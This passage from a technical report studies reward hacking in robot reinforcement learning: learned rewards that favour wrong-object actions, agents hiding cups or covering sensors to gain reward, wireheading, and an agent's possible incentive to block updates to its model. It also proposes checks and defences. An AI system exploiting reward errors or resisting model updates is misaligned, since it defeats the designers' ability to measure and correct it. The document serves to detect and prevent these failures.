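| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

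The two rewards differed by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures. The interval is wide, from 4.2 to 25.0, but it excludes zero, and the researchers chose this comparison before the first trial. The differences in success are too small to distinguish from chance.

### What a good accuracy score can hide

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure of a reward model's accuracy. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. It is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for random scores. On the initial policy's 512 drawer episodes, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850.

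That figure is a weighted average over the two kinds of failure:

AUROC = λ · A(wrong object) + (1 − λ) · A(other)

Each A is the AUROC for successes against one kind of failure, and λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. Failures made up 82.8% of episodes and wrong-object failures 14.1%, so λ = 14.1/82.8 ≈ 0.17. With the measured values:

0.17 · 0.539 + 0.83 · 0.914 ≈ 0.850

Robometer was good at telling successes from attempts in which the arm achieved little, but barely better than chance at telling the right drawer from the wrong one. A model that always scored the wrong drawer above the right one, but otherwise matched Robometer, would still get a respectable average of about 0.76.

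To find out whether Robometer used the name of the drawer at all, the researchers changed the instruction and scored 3,584 stored episodes again:

| Instruction | Mean score when the middle drawer opened | Mean score when only the top drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.01 | 0.02 |

"Opened" here means opened far enough to count as a success or a wrong-object failure. When the instruction was about the cup, every score was close to zero, so the model distinguishes opening a drawer from picking up a cup. But when the instruction named the top drawer, episodes that opened the middle one scored higher than before. RoboReward 8B made the same mistake, with average scores of 4.91 out of 5 for the middle drawer and 4.83 for the top one.

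Subtracting the score under the wrong instruction from the score under the right one does not cancel the error in this example. The result is 0.68 − 0.75 = −0.07 for the middle drawer and 0.62 − 0.60 = +0.02 for the top drawer, so the corrected score favours the wrong drawer.

These results are surprising because Robometer produced no false successes in the bowl experiment. But a bowl usually looks different from the things around it, while the drawers of a cabinet may differ only in position. Liang and colleagues also trained Robometer on mismatched videos and instructions, but they drew these from a very large and varied collection, so the video and instruction in most pairs probably differed in much more than which drawer the robot opened.

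*CriticHack* recommends adding harder examples, in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the same scene, but does not test a model trained on them. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) argues more broadly for such data. It found that three robot reward models gave too much reward to behaviour that human evaluators would penalise, and attributes this to a shortage of recorded failures.

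### Which outcomes become more common

Training made the robot open the wrong drawer more often because it made opening either drawer more common, at the expense of other failures. Confusing the two drawers does not by itself explain the increase, since outcomes that score about the same might be expected to keep their relative frequency, as these roughly did.

The explanation in *CriticHack* uses an idealised form of training that favours high scores but charges the policy for moving away from its initial behaviour. Let τ be one complete execution, r(τ) its score, p₀(τ) its probability under the initial policy and p(τ) its probability after training. Training maximises

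(average of r under p) − β · KL(p, p₀).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(p(τ)/p₀(τ)) under p. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. A large β means weak optimization, the reverse of β in the earlier regret formula. The best p follows in four steps:

1. Written out, the objective is Σ p(τ) · [r(τ) − β ln(p(τ)/p₀(τ))], summed over all executions.
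2. Since r(τ) = β ln exp(r(τ)/β), this equals −β Σ p(τ) ln[p(τ) / (p₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β))].
3. Let Z be the sum of p₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β) over all executions, and let p\*(τ) = p₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β)/Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The objective becomes β ln Z − β · KL(p, p\*).
4. The first term does not depend on p, and the second is largest when p = p\*.

The ideal result of training is therefore

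p(τ) ∝ p₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β).

Each execution's new probability is its initial probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the same formula for language models.

When optimization is weak, r/β is small and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. For a whole class of executions, such as all wrong-object failures, this gives:

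new share ≈ old share · [1 + (mean score of the class − mean score of all executions)/β]

A class of behavior becomes more common if its mean score is above the overall mean. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived this condition in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* for language models that learn to agree with users' false beliefs. Under weak optimization, such agreement becomes more common if answers that agree with the user score higher on average than answers that correct the user.

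Here is the calculation for the drawer, with 1/β set to 0.5 as an example. The mean for other failures follows from the other figures:

| Outcome | Initial share | Mean Robometer score | Share after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 19.9% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 16.1% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | about 0.18 | 64.0% |
| All | 100% | 0.32 | 100% |

Wrong-object failures become more common during training even though they score slightly below successes, because they still score above the overall mean of 0.32. The many other failures keep that mean low.

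The researchers also applied the exact formula, choosing β so that the average Robometer score rose as much as it had in training. The formula predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2 points. Over the eight runs, success rose by 10.0 points and wrong-object failures by 10.2. An exact match was unlikely, because the formula can only change how often the initial policy's behaviours occur, while training can also produce new ones.

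The same reward model could be harmless with a better initial policy. Suppose the robot opened the right drawer in 90% of episodes, the wrong one in 5% and neither in 5%, with the mean scores above. The overall mean would be about 0.616, just above the 0.61 mean for wrong-drawer episodes, so training would slightly reduce the share of those episodes. The danger is greatest when the robot still fails most of the time, and engineers are also most likely to want more training then.

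Under strong optimization, average scores matter less, and the class with the most executions at the very top of the score range comes to dominate. This happened in a simpler set-up, where training could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of random numbers for the diffusion policy to start from. In one drawer run, the untrained chooser had 12 successes and 8 wrong-object failures in 64 episodes. Training on Robometer changed this to 4 successes and 54 wrong-object failures, while training on true completion gave 54 successes and 1 wrong-object failure. In this case, the engineer would have seen the problem in the success rate.

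That set-up covered 20 runs on two tasks, using either Robometer or an older reward model, LIV. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 runs. These included all five drawer runs with Robometer but none of the six with LIV, so the effect depends on the reward model as well as the task.

### The same rule with a cup detector

*CriticHack* tests only learned visual rewards, but the formula uses nothing except scores and outcomes, so it also applies to a reward computed from detected objects. Suppose a robot gets 1 point if the detector reports a red cup in the bin. At first it bins the red cup in 10% of episodes, the blue cup in 10% and nothing in 80%. The detector always recognises the red cup and never reports a cup that is not there, but it sometimes calls a binned blue cup red, at random. Because the policy cannot influence these errors, a binned blue cup is worth its average reward.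 The table gives the shares of episodes in which the robot bins each cup:

| Strength of optimization (1/β) | Blue called red 30% of the time: red cup / blue cup | Blue called red 95% of the time: red cup / blue cup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% / 10% | 10% / 10% |
| 1 | 23% / 11% | 20% / 19% |
| 3 | 66% / 8% | 44% / 38% |
| 5 | 92% / 3% | 55% / 42% |

With the better detector, the robot chooses the wrong cup slightly more often at first, because that cup's reward of 0.30 is above the initial average of 0.13. Once the average passes 0.30, the robot chooses it less often. With the worse detector, the robot chooses the wrong cup more and more often throughout the table. The drawer experiment resembles the case with the worse detector, since Robometer gave the two drawers nearly equal scores.

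### When wrong stacks compete with right ones

In the second task, the arm must put a bright red cube on a wooden block while another cube, the decoy, stands nearby. Half of the 48 demonstrations showed the arm stacking the decoy, so the initial policy stacked either cube. It chose mostly by position, and when the researchers swapped the cubes, it largely kept taking the cube in the same place.

If the policy switches to the other position, a wrong stack replaces a right one, or the reverse. Wrong stacks should therefore become more common if they score higher than right stacks, and scoring above the average for all attempts is not enough.

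With a decoy that was almost the same red as the target, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second of the two positions, whichever cube the arm used. The researchers tried three placements:

| Target and decoy | Mean score, wrong stacks | Mean score, right stacks | Wrong stacks before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy second | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20% → 69% |
| Target second, near-red decoy first | 0.52 | 0.73 | 18% → 0% |
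| Target first, near-red or blue decoy second | about 0.45 | 0.67 | 18% → 0% |

Before any of the training runs, they predicted that wrong stacks would increase only in the first placement, and they were right about all three placements. Training on true success eliminated the wrong stacks in the first placement, so Robometer's reward had caused them. In the other two, training on Robometer also raised the success rate, to 88% and 84%. Its reward was still biased towards the second position when the target stood there, but the bias then pushed the policy towards the right cube.

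In the third placement, the decoy was near-red in some episodes and blue in others. Robometer gave stacks of the blue cube an average score of only 0.17. The policy chose one position for both decoys, so the low scores for blue outweighed the high scores for near-red, and training moved the policy to the first position. Predicting the result separately for each decoy would have given the wrong answer for the near-red one.

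### A check before training

The rule needs only the initial policy's behaviour, so an engineer can apply it before training:

1. Run the initial policy once on a set of test episodes.
2. Label each episode as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every episode with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the episodes they compete with.

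In *CriticHack* the check took 120 to 512 episodes, while one training run took 5,040. A simulator can supply the labels. On a physical robot, a person can label the episodes by watching the videos, which is manageable for a few hundred. *CriticHack* also applied the check to 120 real-arm videos of the initial policy. Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all episodes, so the check would have flagged this reward on real images too. This test came after the simulated training, so it was not a prediction.

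The table gives the check's record in nine studies. "Comparison" is the mean over all episodes for drawers and over right stacks for stacking. The re-rendered reward is a repaired version of Robometer:

| Study | Wrong-object mean | Comparison | Predicted to grow? | Wrong-object rate before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes (made after training) | 14% → 25% |
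| Drawer, RoboReward 8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer with step penalty | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, Robometer, second initial policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes (made after training) | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, re-rendered reward | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, first placement | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, second placement | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% |
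| Stacking, third placement | about 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, re-rendered reward | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20% → 0% |

All nine predictions held. The learned reward produced more wrong-object failures than the true reward in every study marked "yes" and in none of the others. The rise from 14% to 16% is within the margin of error and no larger than the rise under the true reward. Seven of the predictions were made before training, but the one for the main drawer result was not. The nine studies are also not fully independent, because they share two simulated tasks and three initial policies. Each learned reward had three to eight training runs.

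The hardest part of the check is deciding which behaviors compete with each other. If the researchers had compared wrong stacks with all attempts, whose means were between 0.30 and 0.34, they would have predicted that wrong stacking would increase in all three placements and been wrong about two. They would also have found no problem with Robometer in the first drawer study if they had compared wrong drawers, which scored 0.61, with right ones, which scored 0.64. For stacking, they identified the competing behavior by swapping the cubes before training and observing which one the policy took. Someone with a new task would need a similar experiment.

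Stopping training early does not fix a reward that fails the check. When training started from the second initial policy, which had already had some training on Robometer's scores, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points after a quarter of the training, 2.0 after half and 3.8 at the end, while success had risen by 1.1, 3.1 and 8.4 points. Stopping early would have meant fewer of these failures but also less success.

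Changing the reward did help. The researchers trained a small success classifier on 384 simulator-labelled episodes. It gave the second policy's wrong-object failures an average score of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for all episodes. Over six training runs with this classifier as the reward, success rose by 15.8 points and wrong-object failures did not increase. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score worked about equally well, so Robometer added no measurable benefit.

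### Putting the other objects back

The researchers' second repair needs no labels. It removes whatever a robot could gain by moving an object that the instruction does not name. After each simulated episode, the program:

1. restores the saved scene for each of the eight frames;
2. returns every unnamed object to its starting position, leaving the robot and the named objects as they were;
3. renders the frames again and gives them to Robometer with the original instruction.

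If the robot opened the top drawer, the new frames show its arm moving while that drawer stays still. On the drawer task, the average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61.

In three drawer runs with this re-rendered reward, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as when the reward was true completion. In three runs on the first stacking placement, wrong stacks fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, the drawer policies had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on ordinary Robometer scores, and succeeded about as often. When the researchers rendered the frames again without moving anything back, wrong-object failures increased on both tasks, so re-rendering alone does not explain the improvement.

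Withholding the reward whenever an unnamed object moves would be simpler, but it fails on the drawer task because the robot usually nudges the other drawers while opening the right one. Of the initial policy's 88 successes, 85 moved another drawer by more than 1 mm. With that limit, nearly every success would have earned no reward, and training reduced the number of successes from 88 to 25 in 512 episodes. Re-rendering removes the nudge from the picture, so the score for a success is preserved.

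It also removes any sign of damage. A robot that puts both red cups in the bin and knocks the blue cup to the floor would get the same frames as one that left the blue cup alone. The designer would have to add a separate penalty for moving the blue cup.

The repair also requires a simulator that can restore a scene and move objects in it. The physical arm benefited only because its policies were trained in simulation. With such a simulator, a designer can often compute the reward from the objects' true positions instead, which worked just as well on the drawer task. Re-rendering is more useful for tasks where the objects in the instruction are easy to list but a formula for success is hard to write.

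## How accurate must perception be before a reward can rely on it?

An engineer who wants to compute a reward from detected objects has to choose a detector and a tracker, and usually starts with their published scores. To produce a detection score, a program compares the detector's reports with objects that people have labelled. It pairs each report with at most one labelled object. A pair is a true positive (TP), a report without a partner is a false positive (FP), and an object without a partner is a false negative (FN). The two basic scores are:

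- precision = TP/(TP + FP), the share of reports that are correct
- recall = TP/(TP + FN), the share of real objects that the detector finds

If the test images contain 100 cups and the detector reports 95, of which 90 are real, its precision is about 0.95 and its recall is 0.90. A reward for "some red cup is in the bin" depends mainly on precision, and one for "no red cup is on the table" depends mainly on recall.

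Detectors are usually ranked by average precision, which summarises precision across all confidence cutoffs. A reward uses only one cutoff, and the detector with the higher average precision may perform worse at that cutoff.

A detector's score also depends on the rules for pairing its reports with labelled objects. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) describes the rules for nuScenes, a large collection of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. A report counts as correct if its centre lies within a set distance of the centre of a labelled object of the same class, and the score averages over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. Even under the strictest limit, a cup reported on the wrong side of the bin's wall would count as correct. The score also excludes any object that returned no lidar or radar signal. That is fair to the detectors, but a cup hidden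 behind a robot's arm would also return no signal, and the cup reward still depends on it.

Standard scores also weight errors equally even when their consequences differ. According to *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023), neither average precision nor the combined nuScenes score accounts for an object's distance from the car. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) rescored several detectors with a measure that focuses on dangerous position errors, and two of them, PGD and BEVFusion, looked weaker than their standard scores suggested.

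Some researchers therefore judge a detector by how much it changes what the car's planning software does, compared with what the software would do given the true objects. A reward designer can similarly compute f(L(s)) and f(L̂(o)) for the same recorded episodes and count how often they differ, and in which direction.

### One switch in a hundred frames

Tracking scores have to cover identity as well as detection. In *HOTA*, Luiten, Ošep and colleagues (2020) compare three of them:

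- MOTA = 1 − (FN + FP + IDSW)/(number of labelled detections). IDSW counts the times an object's name differs from the one it had when the tracker last detected it.
- IDF1 pairs each real object with at most one track for the whole video, then combines precision and recall over the frames in which the pairs agree.
- HOTA = √(DetA · AssA). DetA is TP/(TP + FN + FP). For AssA, take each correct detection and count the frames in which its object and its track coincide. Divide by that number plus the detections of the object without the track and of the track without the object, and average over all correct detections.

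The full HOTA score averages this result over 19 levels of strictness about how well the boxes must fit.

Suppose two identical cups stand on a table. Cup-21 belongs to the user and cup-22 to a guest. At the end of a 100-frame video, the robot receives +1 if cup-21 is in the bin and −1 if cup-22 is there instead. The robot bins the guest's cup, so the intended reward is −1. The tracker finds both cups in every frame and draws perfect boxes, but at some point it may exchange their names:

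| Names exchanged | MOTA | IDF1 | HOTA | Implemented reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1 |
| In frame 50 only | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.985 | −1 |
| In frame 100 only | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.985 | +1 |
| From frame 51 onwards | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.58 | +1 |

An exchange in the last frame causes two errors in 200 detections, so MOTA falls by only 0.01, but the reward has the wrong sign. MOTA gives a lower score to the harmless exchange in frame 50 because it counts both the mistake and the correction. IDF1 and HOTA do register the long exchange, but they can't distinguish the two short ones, because both average over the video and this reward depends on its last frame.

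Ranking trackers by MOTA is close to ranking their detectors. For the ten best trackers on a pedestrian benchmark in April 2020, Luiten and colleagues found that missed and false detections outnumbered name changes by about 99 to 1 on average. MOTA also ignores a name that passes from one object to another, as long as neither object's own name changes. In their example, one object is present only in the first frame and another only in the second, and a tracker that treats them as the same object gets a perfect 1.0. On the table, the blue cup could leave the picture and a red cup could be given its name and stored colour without lowering the MOTA score.

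The components of HOTA are more useful to a reward designer than the overall score. Association recall falls when the tracker gives one object several names, which inflates a count of different cups. Association precision falls when it gives several objects the same name, which can attach the blue cup's history to a red cup.

### From an error table to the chance of success

A detector's error rates can be combined with a formal description of the task. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) worked out a method in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*. Their example is a car approaching a pavement, which may hold a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. The car must stop just before that point if there is a pedestrian and must not stop otherwise. The method has four steps:

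1. Measure how often the detector gives each label to each kind of object. This is the error table, or confusion matrix.
2. Write the requirement in temporal logic.
3. Fix what is really on the pavement. For each position and speed of the car, and each label the detector might give, look up what the controller would do next, and add the label's probability to that move. The result is a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move between them.
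4. Give the chain and the requirement to a model checker, a program that computes the probability that a run satisfies the requirement.

One of their error tables, with invented values, was:

| Detector's label | Really a pedestrian | Really another object | Really nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Other object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Nothing | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

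A car with a top speed of one cell per step can stop within a single step, so only the label at the last cell matters. If the object on the pavement is not a pedestrian, the car should drive past, and it does so unless that label is "pedestrian". It therefore meets the requirement with probability 13/15, or about 87%.

Now suppose the car starts at ten cells per step with a pedestrian waiting. It can slow down by only one unit per step, and it has just enough road to stop in time. Either "pedestrian" or "other object" makes it slow down, so the detector must output one of those labels nine times in a row and then "pedestrian". The probability of this is (12/15)⁹ · 10/15, or about 9%. (The paper misplaces the decimal point and prints 0.895.) Whether the detector is accurate enough therefore depends on how many acceptable labels the task needs in a row.

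Badithela and colleagues also varied the balance between precision and recall. Higher recall made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian but also to stop unnecessarily, so no setting was best for every requirement.

*Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2023) later applied the method to a real detector. YOLOv3, trained on everyday photographs, found 31 of the 152 labelled pedestrians within 10 metres in a part of nuScenes. A planner may only need to know whether anyone is there, so the paper also gives results by frame. Of the 101 frames with at least one pedestrian within that distance, the detector reported a pedestrian in 27. Twenty of the 101 frames also contained another kind of object, and the detector did not report both in any of them, so a reward for a relation between the two objects would have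 failed in all 20.

With this detector, the car met its requirements only about 20% of the time, even at a top speed of one. Using a separate error table for each 10-metre band of distance, instead of one table for all distances, roughly doubled the computed probability of meeting the requirements at low speeds. The detector was the same in both calculations, so the single average was misleading. In another test, with randomly generated error tables, the probability came close to 1 once the detector recognised more than 99% of pedestrians.

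For a reward, the chain's states would have to include both the task's true progress and the progress the program has recorded. A model checker could then compute the probability that the robot is rewarded for an unfinished task. The earlier figure of 87% for at least one false event in 200 steps comes from the simplest chain of this kind. Like the method in general, that calculation has the main weakness of assuming that errors at different steps are independent. This assumption fails for objects like the red measuring jug.

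### Requirements on perception itself

Another approach is to state how the perception module's output should behave over time. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) can refer to objects in video frames, their classes and the detector's confidence in them. The project page *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems* gives an example. If the detector classifies an object as a cyclist with probability above 0.7, it should still classify that object as a cyclist, with probability above 0.6, in the next five frames. With i for the frame and x for the object's identity:

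for every i and x: cyclist(x, i) > 0.7 → cyclist(x, i + k) > 0.6 for k = 1, …, 5

A program can check this without knowing what the object really is. *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems* (Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues, 2019) uses TQTL to compare the detectors YOLO and SqueezeDet. A later tool, *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021), checks such requirements while detectors and trackers run in a driving simulator.

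TQTL cannot describe overlap or other spatial relations. In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) added these relations in Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL). An STPL formula can require that objects do not jump across the picture between frames, or that every three-dimensional box contains at least one lidar point. These additions make checking slower, so they also identified a restricted form of STPL that a program can check efficiently on recorded data.

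When Hekmatnejad and colleagues ran the object detector SqueezeDet on a public driving dataset, it labeled one object a cyclist in the first two frames and a pedestrian in the third. As an example of the danger, they cite the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car's sensors detected a pedestrian but its software kept changing her classification and so could not predict her path. Their formal logic, STPL, also exposed inconsistent labels in public datasets, so the ground truth used to score a detector can contain errors too.

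A designer could require that a cup on the table in one frame be on the table, in the gripper or in the bin in the next. This check would catch the error when the arm hides cup-22 and the module stops reporting it. But such requirements test only whether the output is consistent, and a consistent output can still be false. The check would miss the measuring jug, which the detector calls a red cup in every frame, and two identical cups whose names are swapped while the arm hides them.

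Badithela and colleagues object that users of TQTL have to mark the important objects in each scenario by hand. A requirement such as "detect this pedestrian" does need that marking, but the cyclist rule doesn't, because it applies to whatever the detector reports.

### What a clean test guarantees

An error table is estimated from a limited number of examples, so its entries are uncertain. Badithela and colleagues mention a 2023 extension of their approach that puts confidence intervals around the entries, for a vision system that guides aircraft along taxiways.

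If a detector's false-success rate is a, the chance that it reports no false successes in n independent failed episodes is (1 − a)ⁿ. For a = 1%, this chance drops below 5% at n = 299. An engineer who tests 299 failed episodes and finds no false successes can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% requires 2,995 failed episodes, again with no false successes.

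Conformal prediction offers a similar guarantee for measurements. Suppose an engineer measures the error in the cup's reported position for 99 placements and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. The error for a new placement has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th error on the list. If the 95th error is 2 cm, the program could count a cup as in the bin only when its reported centre is more than 2 cm inside the edge.

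Both guarantees assume that the new episodes come from the same conditions as the test, which stops being true with the first training update.

Training the detector for its task does not remove the problem. In *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a detector with a reward that included penalties for a simulated car's collisions, needless braking and other faults. The car drove more safely than with the original detector. But the detector had learned which errors matter to one particular controller. A policy in training changes with every update, so the errors that matter to it may change too.

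### How 1% becomes the usual case

Suppose a detector always misclassifies a red cup behind the bin as inside it, but makes no other mistakes. Before training, the robot puts the cup in the bin in 0.25% of episodes, leaves it behind the bin in 1%, and fails in some other way in 98.75%. An engineer who tests the detector on the failed episodes will measure a false-success rate of 1%.

The idealised training formula from the drawer experiment multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here both real and false successes have r = 1 and all other outcomes have r = 0, so training multiplies the first two by the same factor:

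| Factor | Real success | Cup behind bin | Other failure | False-success rate among failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no training) | 0.25% | 1% | 98.75% | 1% |
| 10 | 2% | 9% | 89% | 9% |
| 100 | 11% | 45% | 44% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 19% | 74% | 7% | 91% |

Every row uses the same detector, which would still score 99% on the original test images. The reported success rate rises from 1.25% to 93%, but only 19 percentage points of that reflect real successes.

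With a better starting policy, training produces more real successes, but the detector still misreads the same failures. For example, the robot might initially succeed in 10% of episodes and leave the cup behind the bin in 1%, which the detector misreads as success. If training makes episodes that look successful 1,000 times more likely relative to the others, real success rises to 90% and the misread failures rise to 9%. That may be good enough, but 92% of the remaining failures now look like successes, because training has removed most of the failures that the detector could recognise.

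The required accuracy is a limit on how often the detector reports a false success in the worst situation that the robot can bring about. As with the wrong drawer, a misread situation becomes more common if it earns more than the policy's average reward. If the detector misses 10% of real successes and false rewards are rare elsewhere, a robot that succeeds 2% of the time earns 0.018 on average. A situation that the detector mistakes for success 2% of the time earns 0.02, which is more than that average. At a success rate of 60%, the limit on false successes rises to 0.54.

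### Measuring again during training

The pre-training check in *CriticHack* measures a reward's errors on the initial policy. An engineer can repeat the measurement on the current policy's episodes, which would reveal the problem early in the cup example. By the second row of the table, a sample of 100 episodes would contain about nine cups behind the bin.

Frequent measurement also limits how far the error can drift between tests. If no outcome has become more than five times as common since the last test, a false-success rate of 0.2% of episodes can have risen to at most 1%. The usual penalty for moving away from an earlier policy does not directly ensure this, because it limits the average change, and a rare outcome can become many times more common while adding little to the penalty.

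The labels have to come from a source other than the detector, such as a simulator, a second camera or a person. A person watching the same camera image may also think the cup behind the bin is inside it. Four rounds of 299 labelled failures would total nearly 1,200 episodes, about a quarter of a drawer training run.

Knowing the new error rate does not correct the reward either, because subtracting the same amount from every reported success still leaves real and false successes with equal rewards. The engineer has to identify the misread episodes and retrain the detector on them, and the retrained detector needs a new error table.

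The perception system may also have other weaknesses. Suppose the original 1% consisted of ten different misread situations, each occurring in 0.1% of episodes. If the engineer repairs one and trains again from the start with a factor of 1,000, the share of misread failures falls only from 74% to 72%. A rarer error, occurring once in 10,000 episodes, has a 97% chance of being absent from a sample of 299, and later samples will probably include it only after training has made it more common.

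## Which defences work against which errors?

Fixing misread situations one at a time is slow. Some defences remove a whole class of errors at once, either by ensuring that the robot gains nothing by hiding objects or by adding information that the camera lacks. Most of these defences also withhold some rewards that the robot has earned.

### Counting unseen cups as unfinished

When the arm hides cup-22, the robot gains a point because the program treats a missing row as a missing cup. The designer knows that the scene contains two red cups, so the program can count a red cup as still on the table unless the module detects it in the bin or in the gripper:

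reward = b − (2 − b − g) − 5 if the blue cup has moved

Here b is the number of red cups detected in the bin and g is the number detected in the gripper. The reward starts at −2, as before. Hiding one cup, hiding both, or stacking them so that they merge into one detection now leaves the reward at −2. Binning one cup still raises it to 0, and binning both raises it to +2.

A false detection in the bin still raises the reward, and it does so more under this formula. If a reflection in the bin looks like a red cup, the original formula gives 1 − 2 = −1, a gain of one point. The new formula gives 1 − 1 = 0, a gain of two, because the false detection also lowers the number of cups unaccounted for. To prevent the extra gain, the program could compare the number of red cups it detects on the table with the number unaccounted for, and subtract the larger. The reward is then −1 as long as both real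 cups are in view. But if the robot also hides one of them, the module detects one red cup in the bin and one on the table, and the reward is 0 again.

Under this rule, the robot can also lose points it has earned. A cup at the bottom of the bin may be out of the camera's view, and the program would then count it as on the table. Keeping each cup's last detected location until new evidence arrives would solve this, but it would also preserve mistakes. If the module once mistakenly records cup-22 as in the bin, the robot keeps the point for as long as it keeps the real cup hidden.

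The blue cup needs separate treatment. If the program counts an unseen blue cup as moved, the robot loses five points whenever its arm passes in front of that cup, and it may learn not to reach across the table. Checking the blue cup only at the end of the episode, after the arm has withdrawn, avoids this. No version of the rule protects a stapler that was missing from the object list at the start. The case for these rules rests on arithmetic about a small scene, not on training runs.

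### Paying only after a clear look

A reward function can also withhold the reward until it is clear that the robot has completed the task, as Everitt and colleagues point out. This gives the robot a reason to produce evidence of success. For example, the program could give no reward until the arm has returned to its resting position and the module has detected both red cups in the bin from two viewpoints. If the module found only a partial match, such as the rim of a cup, the robot would have to look again to get the reward. Broxvall and colleagues had to build this behaviour into their robot's planner.

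Existing systems use simpler versions of this idea. *PAKT* (2026) gives the robot a reward of 1 when a learned classifier's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.85. *EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) requires more than 0.95 in two consecutive frames, unless a person confirms the success. Requiring two frames filters out false detections that last a single frame. But the robot's control system runs at 10 steps per second, so the two frames show nearly the same picture, and an error that lasts for a second passes the test. Moving the camera is a stronger check, though it would not expose the red measuring jug.

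### Rewards computed from beliefs

The program can also use past observations to estimate where a hidden cup is. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a general way to do this. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations. The program then applies the designer's formula to the states of that model, weighted by how likely they are:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z), summed over the possible histories z of the model's hidden states

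Here h is the history of actions and observations, and q is the learned model. If the model gives a 97% probability that the hidden cup is still on the table, the cup reward is −1 − 0.97 = −1.97. Hiding the cup gains the robot 0.03 points instead of 1.

Hibbard's main example has three hidden yes-or-no variables that run through a fixed cycle, which chance disrupts in 1% of steps. The agent can observe two of the variables and earns a point whenever its action matches the third. It can also overwrite its own observations, as with Ring and Orseau's delusion box. Doing so gains it nothing, because its expected reward depends on how well it can predict the third variable. Under the example's rules, after about 70 steps without real observations, its best guess would be right only about 72% of the time. So the agent leaves its observations alone. In a world without chance events, it could learn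 the cycle once and would then have no reason to keep observing.

The argument relies on two worked examples, not a general proof. The designer must also describe the cups in terms that match something in a model the agent has not learned yet, and Hibbard accepts that the description may match nothing.

The wording of the formula matters too. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates the inner state of the world from the distortion of the agent's observations. An agent whose formula depends only on the inner state has no incentive to deceive itself. If the formula depends on the reward signal instead, the best possible world is one in which the signal is always 1. The cup task has the same problem. A world model can represent both "no red cup is on the table" and "the detector reports no red cup on the table", and covering the lens makes the second one true.

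Everitt and colleagues show that a reward computed from the whole history can always prevent tampering with the reward's input if some fixed policy reliably does the task, because it can be defined to reward the agent only while it follows that policy. In their grid of rocks and diamonds, this would mean rewarding an agent that steps up, steps right and stops. But a designer who can write down the right movements has little need to train the agent. A useful version would have to recognise success in the history however the agent achieved it, which is much harder.

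Their alternative is to compute the reward from the agent's belief state, the summary of its history that it uses for planning. The reward formula then has to interpret that summary correctly. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If further training changed the agent's model from the first form to the second, an unchanged formula would reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that anticipates such changes may also have a reason to prevent updates to its model. Everitt and colleagues remove this reason by making the agent plan as if its current model will stay in use.

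Even with a stable model, the robot might reach belief states that the formula misinterprets. If a belief state consists of thousands of learned numbers, the designer will probably need a trained classifier to interpret it, and that classifier can also make errors. The beliefs themselves can also be wrong. A model trained to predict observations may not learn to distinguish the measuring jug from a red cup if no later observation will separate them.

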